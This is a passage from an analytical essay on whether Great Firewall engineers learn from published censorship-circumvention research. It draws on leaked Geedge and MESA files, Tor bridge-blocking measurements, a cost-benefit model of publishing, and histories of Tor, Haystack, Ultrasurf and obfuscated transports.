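The blocking began in July 2020, according to an internal Chinese survey leaked in 2025 and summarized by Lantern (2026), which develops a circumvention tool. The report cannot have caused the block, which was already in operation when the report described it. The censor was reacting to ESNI itself, which its designers had developed in public. To find out whether the report then helped the censor, someone would have to retest its workarounds at known dates, alongside comparable ones that had stayed private. Without that comparison, the case is not evidence either way on whether the censor learned from published research.

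The case of ESNI's successor, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), is more informative. ECH hides nearly all of the browser's opening message. According to the leaked survey from June 2024, the GFW blocked ESNI but not ECH. Yet Lantern's *China (Great Firewall)*, an index of leaked material, includes a specification for Chinese filtering equipment that can identify and block both. Engineers in the field understood ECH well enough to plan for blocking it. The GFW may have still let it through because few people in China used it, or because blocking it would have caused too much collateral damage.

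### Bridge addresses that China overlooked

Tor Browser, the standard program for using Tor, comes with a few default bridges. Their addresses are public, so any censor can block them, but in 2016 China was the only country known to try. In *Censors' Delay in Blocking Circumvention Proxies*, David Fifield and Lynn Tsai measured how long China took to block them.

A new default bridge became public in stages. Someone proposed it in Tor's online bug tracker, a developer added it to the source code, testers usually received a trial version through a mailing list, and finally the new version reached users. From December 2015 to June 2016, machines in the United States, China and Iran tried to connect to each bridge every 20 minutes. China blocked the new bridges in five batches:

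| New bridges | First bug-tracker entry | First public release | Blocked in China | Days after first entry | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dec. 3 | Dec. 15 | Dec. 22 | 19 | 7 |
| 6 | Jan. 16 | Jan. 27 | Jan. 29 | 13 | 2 |
| 2 | Jan. 24 | Feb. 5 | Feb. 23 | 30 | 18 |
| 4 | Mar. 12 | Mar. 18 | Mar. 29 | 17 | 11 |
| 3 | Apr. 5 | Apr. 26 | June 1 | 57 | 36 |

China never blocked a bridge before its release, although every address had been in the bug tracker for at least six days by then. Four other bridges served as controls, running on the same servers as some of the blocked ones but on a different port. Their addresses were also in the bug tracker, but they shipped only in Orbot, Tor's version for Android phones, and China did not block them. It also did not block a bridge that Tor gave out only on request. Fifield and Tsai inferred that the censors probably took addresses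 from Tor Browser releases and not from the bug tracker or the source code.

The GFW blocked all the bridges in a batch within 20 minutes, always on a weekday between 10:40 a.m. and about 5 p.m. Chinese time. Fifield and Tsai suspected that a person found the addresses at unpredictable intervals and an automatic process then loaded them. The 18-day delay in February included the Chinese New Year holiday, which fits that explanation. The GFWatch team saw similar delays with websites in 2020. The GFW blocked ccpcoronavirus.com three months after the name reached the team's test lists and covidhaber.net after five months. The team took these delays as a sign that the work was partly manual.

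Blocking a published address takes no skill, so if the censor left some addresses unblocked for 57 days, researchers can't assume that it acts on every technical paper as soon as the paper appears. The comparison is imperfect because different people may read bug trackers and papers, and a paper at a well-known conference is easier to notice than one entry in a bug tracker.

The last batch also shows the risk of inferring causes from dates alone. Fifield (2016) announced the study reported in *Proxy Blocking Latency (preprint)* on a Tor mailing list on May 31, 2016. About 26 hours later, China blocked three bridges that it had tolerated for five weeks. The announcement may not have prompted the block, because a major new version of Tor Browser containing the same bridges had come out on May 30, and China had blocked four earlier batches after releases with no announcement.

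The censors may have learned from the study later. Batke and Edelson write that by 2016 censors were taking proxy addresses from Tor's source code and blocking them before release. Fifield and Tsai did not see this once in their experiment, which ended on June 4. If both accounts are right, China began watching the source code within months of a paper showing that it was not doing so. That would be a better example of learning than any of the GFWeb repairs, because the earlier behavior is so well documented. But Tor was adding default bridges in nearly every release at the time, so the censor had a reason to look for them sooner even without the paper.

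### Published attacks that censors did not use

If censors routinely learned from papers, the methods they use should resemble the ones that researchers publish. Tschantz and colleagues tested this in their 2016 survey, whose title stands for "systematization of knowledge". For the research side they collected 55 circumvention designs and evaluations of designs. For the censors' side they used 31 measurement studies, together with blog posts and bug reports from people who ran the tools. Tschantz and colleagues found three mismatches:

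- Researchers mostly asked whether a censor could recognize a tool while someone was using it. Real censors mostly attacked earlier steps, when users look for the software, obtain a server's address or set up the connection.
- Researchers studied complex traffic analysis and ways of manipulating traffic at full network speed. Censors preferred cheap passive monitoring, or active probing.
- Many of the attacks that researchers considered would misfire when the network lost packets. Censors favored attacks that did not risk blocking legitimate connections for that reason.

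China's campaign against Tor follows this pattern. China did not need advanced attacks from the literature to block Tor's website and relays, collect bridge addresses or spot Tor's unusual ciphers. Researchers learned from the censor about active probing, the most inventive step. China was using it by late 2011, and Ensafi and colleagues published a detailed study of it in 2015.

The survey is fairly good evidence that publishing an attack does not lead censors to adopt it. It can't show that censors were unaware of the attack, since they may have read the paper and decided that the method required too many resources. Fifield (2017), in *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship*, argues for modeling a censor by its priorities and limited resources, not only by its capabilities. Lantern describes an internal bug report about one such limit. At a test site in Xinjiang, a machine-learning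 plug-in for recognizing encrypted voice traffic slowed the filtering equipment until it lost packets, and turning the plug-in off solved the problem.

The comparison is also old and relies heavily on Tor, which documents its own blocking unusually well. Wendzel and colleagues still cited the mismatch in 2025, but the GFW had already moved closer to the academic literature. Its 2021 rules for fully encrypted traffic test for statistical randomness, although they require little enough computation to fit the older pattern.

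### What the Geedge and MESA files show

Until 2025, outsiders could mostly only guess what the GFW's engineers read. *Geedge Cases*, by Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, describes a leak on September 11 of that year, when the hacktivist collective Enlace Hacktivista released 572 gibibytes of internal files from two closely connected organizations, Geedge Networks and MESA. Geedge sells filtering systems in China and to foreign governments, including those of Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. Its chief scientist is Fang Binxing, often called the father of the GFW. MESA is a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

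The two organizations do research and development for the GFW but do not operate it. However, *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) links Geedge's code to equipment deployed in the GFW.

Lantern has used an AI model to index many of the files. A typical entry pairs a summary or quotation of a file with Lantern's advice to tool developers. The quotations are good evidence of what the staff wrote, but the summaries need checking against the originals. The advice is inference, and Lantern has reason to assume the worst because these engineers try to detect its software.

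Some Geedge and MESA staff write censorship research themselves, so these suppliers don't need the published literature to learn about that work. Zheng Chao helped found MESA in 2012 and later became Geedge's chief technology officer, according to Wu in *Geedge & MESA Leak*. A forum discussion reproduced under the same title identifies Zheng as a coauthor of censorship papers that circumvention developers had already been discussing. MESA's head coauthored a 2024 paper on VPNChecker, which finds VPN servers by probing several of their ports, and the paper reports a deployment inside an internet provider's network.

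There is direct evidence that they read other people's work too. The June 2024 survey that dates the ESNI block is a MESA document on outside research into censorship systems, including OONI, Augur, GFWatch and papers from the leading security conferences. In the Chinese passage that Lantern quotes, the staff say they want to strengthen the censorship system, reduce the losses that such research causes it and keep it secure. A separate survey of published active-probing techniques was meant to assess their research value and whether they were feasible in "real projects", in the wording Lantern quotes.

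One MESA reader's notes on a 2024 paper about detecting disguised proxies read like a product evaluation. The reader thought the GFW could tolerate the method's false-positive rate of under 0.6%, but listed its drawbacks: no public code, no tests on QUIC, and a detection rate that fell from 60–80% to 10–30% when a tool combined several connections into one. The 0.6% figure matches a 2023 estimate of the share of ordinary connections that the GFW's rules for fully encrypted traffic would block, so the benchmark may also have come from outside research, though the match could be a coincidence.

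MESA's researchers also tested published techniques, including DPYProxy, a public tool that splits the message containing a site's name. They ran it against the GFW from inside China, and it got through whenever the GFW had not also blocked the server's IP address. A student at MESA's parent institute built attack tools drawing on Geneva and similar systems, ran them against "a specific country's" filtering equipment and recommended defenses. According to Lantern, the student had to change the work's title because reviewers considered the term "censorship middlebox" too sensitive.

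Another thesis project, from 2024, looked for ways to detect censorship researchers. According to Lantern, the system flagged any address that sent one destination requests about more than a set number of different domains, between 500 and 2,000. Lantern says it was meant to catch GFWatch, GFWeb, OONI and Censored Planet, and that the stated goals included reducing what filtering equipment reveals under such testing. Hoang and colleagues had seen no blocking aimed at their GFWeb machines by September 2023, so there is no sign that the GFW was using a system like this while they collected their data.

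These files give some support to the "perhaps" in the GFWeb paper. An internal note reports almost perfect detection of Geneva's traffic in tests on recorded data, mainly because Geneva's exchanges averaged about 150 bytes and normal ones 1,000 to 30,000. People close to the GFW evidently wanted to defeat Geneva. But the note describes laboratory research and doesn't mention the 350-second penalty.

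Some files suggest that outside papers can be useful to Chinese engineers even when they are about the GFW. One MESA student compiled what was known about how the GFW detects Shadowsocks, apparently as background for the lab's own detection work. The survey of active probing lists the GFW's five known probe types from published studies. Someone else at the lab sent altered web requests to filters in China, Russia and India to compare their weaknesses, much as a foreign researcher would. People with full access to the GFW's design would have little need to do this, so a paper may help the GFW's suppliers even if its operators learn nothing from it.

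None of these documents records engineers changing the live GFW because of a particular paper. Lantern still advises developers to assume that teams connected with the GFW act on published details within about one publication cycle. The MESA survey is good evidence that such teams collect research to act on it, but it doesn't establish how often they succeed or how long it takes. Student theses and reading notes are a poor guide to deployment, since universities everywhere produce prototypes that are never deployed.

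The same leak contains plenty of evidence for independent discovery. One specification describes equipment that sends test traffic through the network to measure how often its own blocks of QUIC, ESNI and ECH fail. Such a system could expose a gap without help from a paper. MESA's work on VPN detection gathered more than 10,000 server addresses belonging to the circumvention tool Psiphon. One of MESA's projects for identifying proxy providers followed academic work on "bulletproof" hosting companies, which shelter online criminals. That academic work is ordinary security research and may have been done without any thought of censorship.

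The suppliers also have little need for researchers' lists to find sites. Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the leak and tested them from China, Myanmar, Pakistan and Algeria. Of the names censored in at least one of these countries, about 299,000 (93.7%) were missing from the two lists researchers use most. The largest collections in the files appear to come from monitoring live traffic. Blocklists are rare in the leak, so the names are ones that interested Geedge or its customers, and Geedge's equipment did not necessarily block them.

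### How strong each case is

There is much stronger evidence that censorship engineers read research than that they act on it. People who supply the Great Firewall will probably read a paper published at a leading security conference. It is harder to predict whether they will use it. The cases suggest considering how burdensome the change would be for them and whether they would soon have discovered the idea without the paper.

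| Claim | Strength of the evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at GFW suppliers read censorship research and look for uses for it | Strong | Checking the original files against Lantern's summaries |
| China overlooked public bridge addresses for weeks | Strong for 2015–16 | Repeating the experiment with current Tor releases |
| Censors leave most published attacks unused | Moderate, and dated | Repeating the comparison with blocking since 2016 |
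| China began reading Tor's source code because of the delay study | Weak to moderate | Exact dates of blocks in the second half of 2016 |
| The GFW corrected its DNS rules because of the GFWatch paper | Weak to moderate | GFWatch's daily records for listed and unlisted rules |
| The GFW learned from a paper to reassemble split messages | Weak | Dated tests around the change |
| The 350-second penalty is a reaction to Geneva | Very weak | The date it began, and whether it follows test traffic or only certain names |
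| The 2020 ESNI report changed the GFW's blocking | None either way | Dated retests of its workarounds |

The leaked source code may eventually provide a better test than any measurement from outside. Its repositories record who changed which file and when. If a change fixed a gap within weeks of a paper describing it, and a note with the change named the paper, that would be close to proof that the censors had learned from it. Nobody had carefully analyzed the code when Wu wrote about the leak in September 2025. Ablove and colleagues have since published the first analysis of a core component, but nobody has yet compared the dates of the changes with the dates of papers.

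## Weighing who gains more: the argument from unequal resources

Engineers who supply the Great Firewall read censorship research and look for uses for it, so a researcher has to assume that the censor will see the paper. The usual defense of publishing anyway is that tool developers gain more from a paper than the censor does. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The censor has more staff and money than the people who build circumvention tools.
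2. The censor sees all the traffic that crosses the border and knows how its own equipment works.
3. Tool developers are few, and they depend on public knowledge about the censor.
4. A publication therefore adds more to what developers know than to what the censor knows.

Researchers seldom spell this argument out, and it tends to appear as a sentence or two in the ethics section. Habib and colleagues, defending their study of commercial proxy services, wrote that "Chinese authorities likely know far more than we have been able to glean". Chen and colleagues were more careful in their paper on Snowflake. They conceded that it could save a censor some effort, but argued that "a well-resourced nation-state censor" could have discovered the attacks by itself, since the attacks use only interfaces open to anyone. In *Censorship in the Wild*, Chaabane, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2014) analyzed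 leaked logs from Syria's filters. They acknowledged that the results "may be beneficial to entities on either side of censorship", but replied that the analysis would also help people design tools.

A censor learns nothing from reading what it already knows, but if it only could have found something out, reading it saves time and may let the censor block people sooner. The argument also rests on comparing how much each side learns, but how many people can get online matters more than that. Developers might learn a great deal from a paper and the censor only one small thing, and the paper would still do harm if that were enough to block a popular tool.

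### Staff, money and bureaucracy

The censor has an advantage in staff, though its size is hard to measure. Wu describes the GFW as a collection of systems that permanent agencies run, with outside organizations winning contracts for parts of the work. One of these organizations, the MESA laboratory, kept a history that lists 23 people who joined between 2012 and 2016, not counting students. According to the same history, the lab's contracts were worth more than 35 million a year by 2016, presumably in yuan.

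Circumvention projects can be much smaller. In October 2022 two anonymous researchers released a version of Shadowsocks modified to get past the GFW's block on fully encrypted traffic. They hadn't had time to support the latest edition of Shadowsocks, and they asked for volunteers to write a version for iPhones.

The same researchers doubted that the censor's size made it fast. The note they posted with the software, gfw-report's *Sharing a modified Shadowsocks as well as our thoughts* (2022), argues that inflexibility is the censor's basic weakness. A new blocking method has to pass through early research, grant applications, formal research, product development, debugging, trials on real traffic and a limited deployment before it goes nationwide. If a developer can write a tool in an afternoon and the censor needs six months to block it, the tool is worth releasing even with obvious flaws.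 The note uses the same idea to explain why the GFW tends to introduce new methods just before sensitive political dates, which leaves developers little time to get around them while it matters most.

A pseudonymous developer, klzgrad, disagreed the same day, arguing that much of this work had moved from academic projects to companies that compete to deliver working systems and may go bankrupt if they fail. A laboratory with a few graduate students can't keep up with dozens of simple, improvised tools, but a company can hire enough engineers to do it. Machine learning had also made the costs more predictable, because a company could buy more computing power instead of hiring another expert on network protocols.

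The researchers called their release an experiment in how fast each side would react, but the results are hard to interpret. One user set up the software on two newly rented servers, and both addresses were blocked before noon the next day. Another had moved about a gigabyte of data without being blocked. Neither report shows whether the GFW recognized the modified traffic or blocked the servers for some other reason. The fixes for fully encrypted traffic reportedly still worked four months after the note publicly explained one of them. That supports the view that the censor is slow, but the test ended the next month, when the GFW stopped this kind of blocking.

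Geedge's leaked code suggests that a commercial supplier has delays too. Researchers who analyzed the code, quoted in Cimpanu (2026), *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, found that parts of it were copied from several other organizations and that an update to one database had made the core filtering program restart. A company in that position might add a feature quickly and then spend months making it stable.

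Defenders of publication sometimes argue both that the censor has the staff to discover everything itself and that it is too slow to act. These claims are in tension, because a paper that tests a tool is worth more to a censor whose engineers are too slow or too busy to test it themselves. But a paper can replace only the research stage. The censor still has to do the development, debugging and trials.

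### What the censor sees and what it notices

A censor sees far more traffic than any researcher. Geedge and MESA apparently collected domain names from live traffic, and file names reported by Sheffey and colleagues suggest that some came from Ethiopia. Access like this makes some published methods nearly useless to a large censor. *Automated Discovery of Internet Censorship by Web Crawling* (Darer, Farnan and Wright, 2018) describes a program that followed links from known blocked sites to find others. Leaving out the thousand most popular sites, it found 1,454 blocked domains in China, where the leading public list had 127. The researchers admitted that a censor could use the same method to find more sites to block. But a state that can already list the sites people visit has little need to look for them by following links.

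Censors may not notice flaws in their filters even when they have the data to find them. In the Syrian logs from the summer of 2011, Chaabane and colleagues found that the filters blocked requests containing the word "proxy", which broke parts of Google's toolbar and some advertising networks. One of the seven filtering devices blocked Tor for several days while the others let it through. Syrian officials had the same logs and could have found both problems, but the logs cover only nine days, so we can't tell from them how long it took anyone to notice. The GFW's over-broad DNS rules were a bigger mistake of this kind, and its operators could have checked them at any time.

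The GFW's engineers may not know the whole system either. According to Cimpanu, only one of the three known kinds of device that forge DNS answers matches Geedge's code, and other suppliers presumably built the rest. An engineer who works on one kind may know little more about the others than an outsider does. This would help explain why a MESA student compiled published findings on how the GFW detects Shadowsocks.

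When a paper describes a weakness in a circumvention tool, knowledge of the tool matters far more than the censor's knowledge of its own equipment, and the developers know the tool better. But people can know about a weakness and neglect it. Snowflake's maintainers already knew that a hostile volunteer could run a proxy and attract users to it, but had given the problem low priority. Chen and colleagues then showed in simulations that such a proxy could receive a large share of users, urged the maintainers to address it, and discussed countermeasures with them. A manager at a filtering company could also respond to the same figures by giving higher priority to an attack the company already knew about.

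### Whether developers need the paper itself

Developers use the research, and one finding can serve many projects. According to Wu, Lantern and V2Ray also adopted the ways around the block on fully encrypted traffic. GFW Report's *A practical guide to defend against the GFW's latest active probing* grew out of work on Shadowsocks, but it tells developers of other tools that the advice applies to them too. When Anonymous, Bock and colleagues reported that the GFW was blocking random-looking traffic, they released a temporary workaround and the code behind their findings, so anyone could repeat the tests.

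Researchers could have given much of this help privately. Wu and colleagues had shared their fixes for fully encrypted traffic before their paper came out. But private messages reach only the developers a researcher knows about, and would miss most of the anonymous operators who sell proxy subscriptions in China. Publication itself therefore adds help for the people private messages would miss, a public record, and the chance for other researchers to check the work. Ethics sections usually count the whole benefit of the research, which is larger.

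Developers also have sources other than measurement papers. Ablove and colleagues built and ran a copy of Geedge's firewall from the leaked code. A developer with a copy could test a disguise without sending anything to China, though the GFW's other equipment might still detect a disguise that passed. The censor's suppliers also publish research, and Lantern advises developers to read MESA's papers on classifying traffic as a direct sign of what Geedge's products do.

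### Weaker censors and their suppliers

The argument from unequal resources applies mostly to China. Wendzel and colleagues cite a study of 70 countries by Master and Garman, which found censors still using methods that are easy to bypass. A government that relies on such methods has much more to learn from a paper on the Great Firewall than China does.

The benefits to users may not carry over to other countries as well as the lessons for censors do. In January 2023 Outline added a feature that disguised the first bytes of a connection, one way around the GFW's rules. People soon wrote in the discussion under gfw-report's note that the feature did not work in Iran.

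Governments with little expertise have long bought filters from abroad. The devices in the Syrian logs came from the American company Blue Coat, which denied authorizing the sale. Such governments can now also buy China's methods. InterSecLab, a research group that studied the leaked files, counted five foreign governments among Geedge's customers, one of which it could not identify. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship technology* (2025) reports that Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar gained technology they had not had before. In Pakistan, Geedge seems to have replaced Sandvine, a Canadian company that the United States put on a sanctions list in February 2024.

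These sales could make papers matter less. According to Lantern's summary of InterSecLab's findings, a government that wants filtering as good as the GFW can now buy it instead of spending years building it. Such a government has no reason to reconstruct China's methods from a conference paper.

The sales could also spread a paper's lessons faster. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* reports that foreign customers can receive new features through software updates after Geedge has tested them in China. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) adds that the customers don't need skilled staff, because employees in China manage the systems remotely. If one Geedge engineer turns a paper into a working feature, five foreign governments could receive it in the next update.

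The first effect probably outweighs the second for a method that the GFW already uses. Geedge's customers may well have the method already, and the paper matters mainly to governments that build their own filters or buy them elsewhere. The second effect is more worrying for a weakness that nobody has exploited, because a supplier could start exploiting it in several countries at once.

Other governments may learn more from the leak than from any paper. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* warns that some may try to copy the exposed software. The code's poor quality would slow them down, but a group of academics got it running within a year.

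### Whether the censor already uses the technique

Publication is easiest to defend when the paper explains a block already in place, because the censor can learn little from it beyond the workarounds. A paper that reveals an unexploited weakness in a tool may give the censor a new method, even though the tool's developers could have learned everything they needed from a private message.

It can be hard to tell whether a censor knows about a weakness it isn't using. *On Modeling the Costs of Censorship* (2014) points out that a tool may be easy to block and still work because it has too few users to attract the censor's attention. A paper about the weakness would then reveal little, but it might draw the censor's attention to the tool. Researchers therefore have to estimate how likely the censor is to know already.

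### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how the parts of the decision combine. The unit is the user-month, which is one person's access to the open internet for one month. Each expected loss or gain is a probability multiplied by the number of users and the number of months.

Suppose a tool with 1,000,000 users has a weakness that the censor has not yet exploited. Publishing the weakness has a 0.3 chance of getting the tool blocked 6 months earlier, an expected loss of 0.3 × 1,000,000 × 6, or 1.8 million user-months of access. The paper also has a 0.5 chance of helping the developers of other tools, which the censor already blocks, restore access for 200,000 users 4 months sooner. That is an expected gain of 0.5 × 200,000 × 4, or 0.4 million user-months, so publishing has an expected net loss of 1.4 million user-months.

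Now suppose the developers have fixed the weakness and 80% of users have updated before the paper appears. Only 200,000 people are still exposed, so the expected loss falls to 0.36 million and the balance becomes slightly positive.

| Situation (invented figures, in millions of user-months) | Expected loss | Expected gain | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has updated | 1.8 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| 80% of users have updated | 0.36 | 0.4 | +0.04 |
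| The censor already exploits the weakness | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |

The last row assumes that the censor already blocks the tool, so publication can't make the block happen sooner. It doesn't count any users of this tool who would get back online because of the paper.

The gain of 0.04 million is too small to rely on. If 75% of users had updated instead of 80%, the balance would be −0.05 million. If waiting for the updates delayed the help to other tools by a month, it would be −0.06 million. A second country with 100,000 exposed users and the same risk of earlier blocking would add a loss of 0.18 million and bring the balance to −0.14 million. The updates matter much more than any of these changes because they save 1.44 million user-months, more than three times the total benefit expected from publication. If the researchers could reach the other tools' developers privately, they could get much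 of the 0.4 million without publishing.

Developers can sometimes estimate how many people use their tool and how many have updated. Nobody has measured the other inputs:

- the chance that a paper leads a censor to block something sooner, and how much sooner;
- the chance that a paper helps the developers of another tool, and how much longer they would have taken without it;
- the number of users in other countries whose governments would learn from the paper.

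China's delay in blocking new Tor bridges is the closest thing to a measurement of how long a censor needs to put a technical paper to use, but it is weak evidence for that.

The calculation also assumes that a block keeps working once it starts. Chen and colleagues found that a list of all the Snowflake proxy addresses collected up to a given day covered about 80% of the proxies they saw the next day, but only about 65% after a week. To keep blocking Snowflake, a censor that copied their method would have to keep collecting addresses.

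Some user-months also matter more than others. When internet shutdowns in Iran drove up demand for Snowflake in June 2025, Chen and colleagues ended their measurements early to avoid burdening the system while people needed it. Losing access in a month like that is much worse than losing it in a quiet one, and if gfw-report is right about the GFW's timing, new blocks tend to arrive when people most need access.

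## Designing tools that survive publication: open design against secrecy

A researcher who finds a weakness in a circumvention tool has to decide whether publishing it would help developers enough to justify the risk to users. Developers can make that decision easier by designing tools that a censor can't easily block even after reading how they work.

Cryptographers have designed systems to survive disclosure since the nineteenth century. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key overnight, but if its security depends on keeping the cipher's design secret, one captured manual forces it to re-equip and retrain everyone. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle therefore rely only on secrets they can replace quickly.

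Circumvention is harder than encryption in one respect, because a circumvention project has to give server addresses to strangers, some of whom work for the censor, whereas an army gives its encryption keys only to trusted officers.

### Tor's 2006 design

In *Design of a blocking-resistant anonymity system* (2006), Dingledine and Mathewson applied the principle to blocking. Tor then had fewer than a thousand relay addresses, all on a public list, so a censor could easily have blocked them all. The two developers kept the design and source code public, partly so that users, or experts they hired, could check whether Tor was safe. They kept only a few replaceable items secret.

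The most important secrets were the addresses of bridges. A central server, the bridge authority, would track them all but give a bridge's current address only to someone who already knew that bridge's identity key, a long, unique number. A user could therefore find a bridge again after its address changed, and a censor couldn't simply download the list.

New users still had to learn a first address, so Dingledine and Mathewson proposed dividing the bridges into eight pools. The authority would combine each bridge's identity key with a secret known only to the authority, hash the result, and use the first three bits to choose the pool. Each pool in use would distribute addresses differently. One would release them in time slots, another would choose them by the requester's network, and others would use email or chains of personal trust. Two pools would stay in reserve in case all the other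 methods failed at once. Because outsiders couldn't predict a bridge's pool, a censor that volunteered its own bridges couldn't fill a chosen pool with them.

The paper also proposed giving each bridge a password. Anyone who connected without it would see something like an ordinary web server. Later, obfs4 put this idea into practice.

Dingledine and Mathewson didn't expect any single method of distribution to last. Users need only one that works, while a censor has to divide its staff among all of them. China posed as enough ordinary users to collect the website's bridges, without needing any flaw in the code, and soon collected the email bridges too. The open design had held up, but Tor was running out of secret bridge addresses. By October 2011 it was giving out 176 bridges through the website and 201 by email, and had 165 left for everything else.

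### Ten ways to find a bridge

Those figures come from *Ten ways to discover Tor bridges* (Dingledine, 2011), a list of attacks on his own system. He thought it was a good time to publish because the contest over bridges was not yet intense in most countries, and China was already blocking bridges faster than Tor could supply new ones. He invited researchers to pick an attack and start working on it, and in the last heading he asked what he had missed.

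The second attack on the list needs only one volunteer relay. An ordinary Tor user enters the network through a guard, a relay that Tor has marked as suitable for the first step. A bridge user enters through a bridge instead, and the bridge used to connect directly to the next relay. A censor could therefore run a relay without the guard mark and record the addresses that connected to it. Only bridges and other relays would connect, and relay addresses are public, so any address missing from the public list belonged to a bridge.

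To make it harder for censors to find bridges by running relays, Dingledine planned to have each bridge choose a few guards of its own and send all its users' traffic through them. The bridge would connect only to those guards, so a censor would have to run one of them to discover it this way. However, the extra step on the route would slow down people whose connections were already slow.

In the tenth attack, the censor starts from a few known bridges and watches the national firewall to see who connects to them. It then checks what other addresses those people use, finds more bridges, and repeats. The defense is to divide users and bridges into closed groups, so that the attack exposes only one group. But if friends tend to share bridges, the groups may match social circles, and a censor who uncovers one learns who knows whom. Dingledine left that problem open.

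Censors already knew much of the list or could have read it elsewhere. China had used the first attack, on the distribution of bridge addresses, and Iran had twice used the ninth, recognizing Tor's encrypted connections at the firewall. Academic papers had described the second and the fifth. Publishing the eighth was probably riskier. The bridge authority regularly connected to every bridge to check that it worked, so someone who tapped the authority's line could learn the whole list of bridges. Dingledine cited no earlier use of this attack and had no settled fix. He was betting that outside researchers would find one before a censor tapped the line.

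### Two tools that kept their designs secret

Two activists, Austin Heap and Daniel Colascione, developed Haystack, an anti-censorship tool for Iranians, after the disputed 2009 election. According to CBS News' *Anti-Censorship Tool for Iranians Withdrawn, Security Flaws Cited*, they claimed that its traffic was "exceptionally difficult to detect, much less block". HuffPost recounts that the US government granted it an export license and that major news organizations praised it. Hardly anyone outside the project had examined it. One reader of the blog Oblomovka recalled a statement on Haystack's website that the project would not release the source code because the Iranian government could use it to defeat the tool.

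The blog's owner, Danny O'Brien, had urged Heap in July 2009 to get an independent audit, and he described on the blog how the project ended. On Friday, September 10, 2010, the security researcher Jacob Appelbaum brought O'Brien concerns about Haystack. Heap agreed to shut down the servers. Appelbaum then obtained a copy of the program, and by Sunday evening he was using it through the servers that Heap said were off. O'Brien watched this happen while Heap insisted on the phone that it was impossible.

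Copies had also spread beyond the official testers to people the project could not reach, so the critics went public on Monday. The EFF, a digital rights group, told users to stop using all versions immediately. OpenNet Initiative's *Anticensorship Tool Proves Too Good to Be True* (2010) reported Appelbaum's warning that Haystack left clues about who was using it and what they had read. Colascione resigned within a day.

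The secrecy had kept out friendly reviewers for more than a year, but a determined examiner got past it in about two days. O'Brien wrote that open and closed systems both need independent audits, and he didn't blame closed code itself. He also withheld the details of the flaws because users might still be in danger.

Ultrasurf is a harder case, because it had a large following and a record of getting past censors. Its makers, UltraReach, had run it since 2002. Appelbaum, who by then worked for Tor, spent a few months of 2011 reverse-engineering the Windows program, learning how as he went. He reported in the Tor Project's *Ultrasurf* (2012) that commercial filtering equipment of a kind already in use in Syria could recognize and block it. The program had fixed cryptographic keys built in and lacked forward secrecy, which keeps previously recorded traffic unreadable when someone later obtains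 a long-term key. UltraReach also kept logs and had given some to law enforcement.

UltraReach replied that the report described older versions and that the problems were superficial or already fixed. It wrote that publication would otherwise have amounted to giving oppressive governments "a roadmap to monitor our users and acquire their information". Collin Anderson, who had mediated between the two sides, confirmed that most of the problems were fixed by then. But he said the fixes were made because of Appelbaum's work and came shortly before publication, with the final version released that same week. UltraReach's supporters suspected that Appelbaum was motivated by rivalry, and he agreed that the two projects almost certainly shared some funders. That is a reason to check his findings, though UltraReach confirmed several of them in its reply.

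The better argument for closed code appears in *Defeat Internet Censorship* (2007), a white paper from the Global Internet Freedom Consortium, an alliance that included Ultrasurf. It suggests that a few leading closed tools evaded the Great Firewall by exploiting its unpublished weaknesses. Releasing their source code would have shown the firewall's engineers what to repair. The paper also warned that China could easily block Tor because Tor's public code contained the addresses of its first contact points. The consortium was promoting its members' products, but China did block Tor's public relays two years later.

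This argument holds for flaws in the censor's equipment, which the censor will fix once it knows about them, but not for flaws in the tool. The censor can download the program and take it apart, as Appelbaum did, so the people most likely not to know about a built-in key are the users who depend on the program.

### What a censor gains from reading about a transport

Tor's transports use three strategies for disguise, and a published description gives away a different amount in each.

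#### Looking like nothing

Reading the obfs4 specification doesn't help a censor confirm a particular bridge without its secret, but the censor does learn to look for traffic that is random from the first byte. Dixon and colleagues describe a randomness test that picked out Tor's randomizing transports while misclassifying only 0.2% of ordinary traffic on a university network. China's censor later used a similar idea against all fully encrypted protocols. obfs4's strategy also depends on the censor blocking only what it recognizes. A censor that permits only familiar protocols would block obfs4 without identifying it.

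obfs4 was still the most widely used transport in Russia in January 2026, according to a user-support report from the Tor Project, although most of the country's mobile providers were reportedly blocking it. One user's test, recorded in the Tor Project's issue tracker, found that connections stalled on mobile networks while small packets still got through. The tester could not tell whether the network was blocking the protocol or the addresses. In China the weak point is the supply of addresses. The Tor Project's support team reported in February 2026 that the GFW was collecting obfs4 bridges, and it was steering Chinese users to a newer transport, WebTunnel.

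#### Imitating another protocol

Around 2012 several research groups tried to disguise Tor traffic as something familiar, such as a Skype call. Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, in *The Parrot is Dead* (2013), examined three of these systems, SkypeMorph, StegoTorus and CensorSpoofer, and found that someone controlling a single Wi-Fi access point could distinguish each from the traffic it imitated. Two of them carefully copied the packet sizes of a Skype video call but left out the second connection that carries a real call's control messages. StegoTorus's fake web server did not behave like any real one.

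Houmansadr and colleagues argued that such mistakes could not be patched one by one. An imitation has to copy the main protocol, its side channels, the way each responds to the other, and the reaction to every error. It even has to reproduce the bugs of one particular program, since a server that handles some errors like Microsoft's software and others like a competitor's can be identified as a fake. The censor needs to find only a few differences. Publication is therefore especially harmful to an imitation, because a paper that lists what the designers copied also helps the censor work out what they left out.

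Dixon and colleagues thought the verdict went too far. None of the three systems was in real use, so Houmansadr and colleagues had tested stand-ins. Houmansadr and colleagues also hadn't measured how often their tests would flag innocent traffic. Later work found that some of the tests would have wrongly flagged 37% of it, which would make them useless to most censors, though others performed well.

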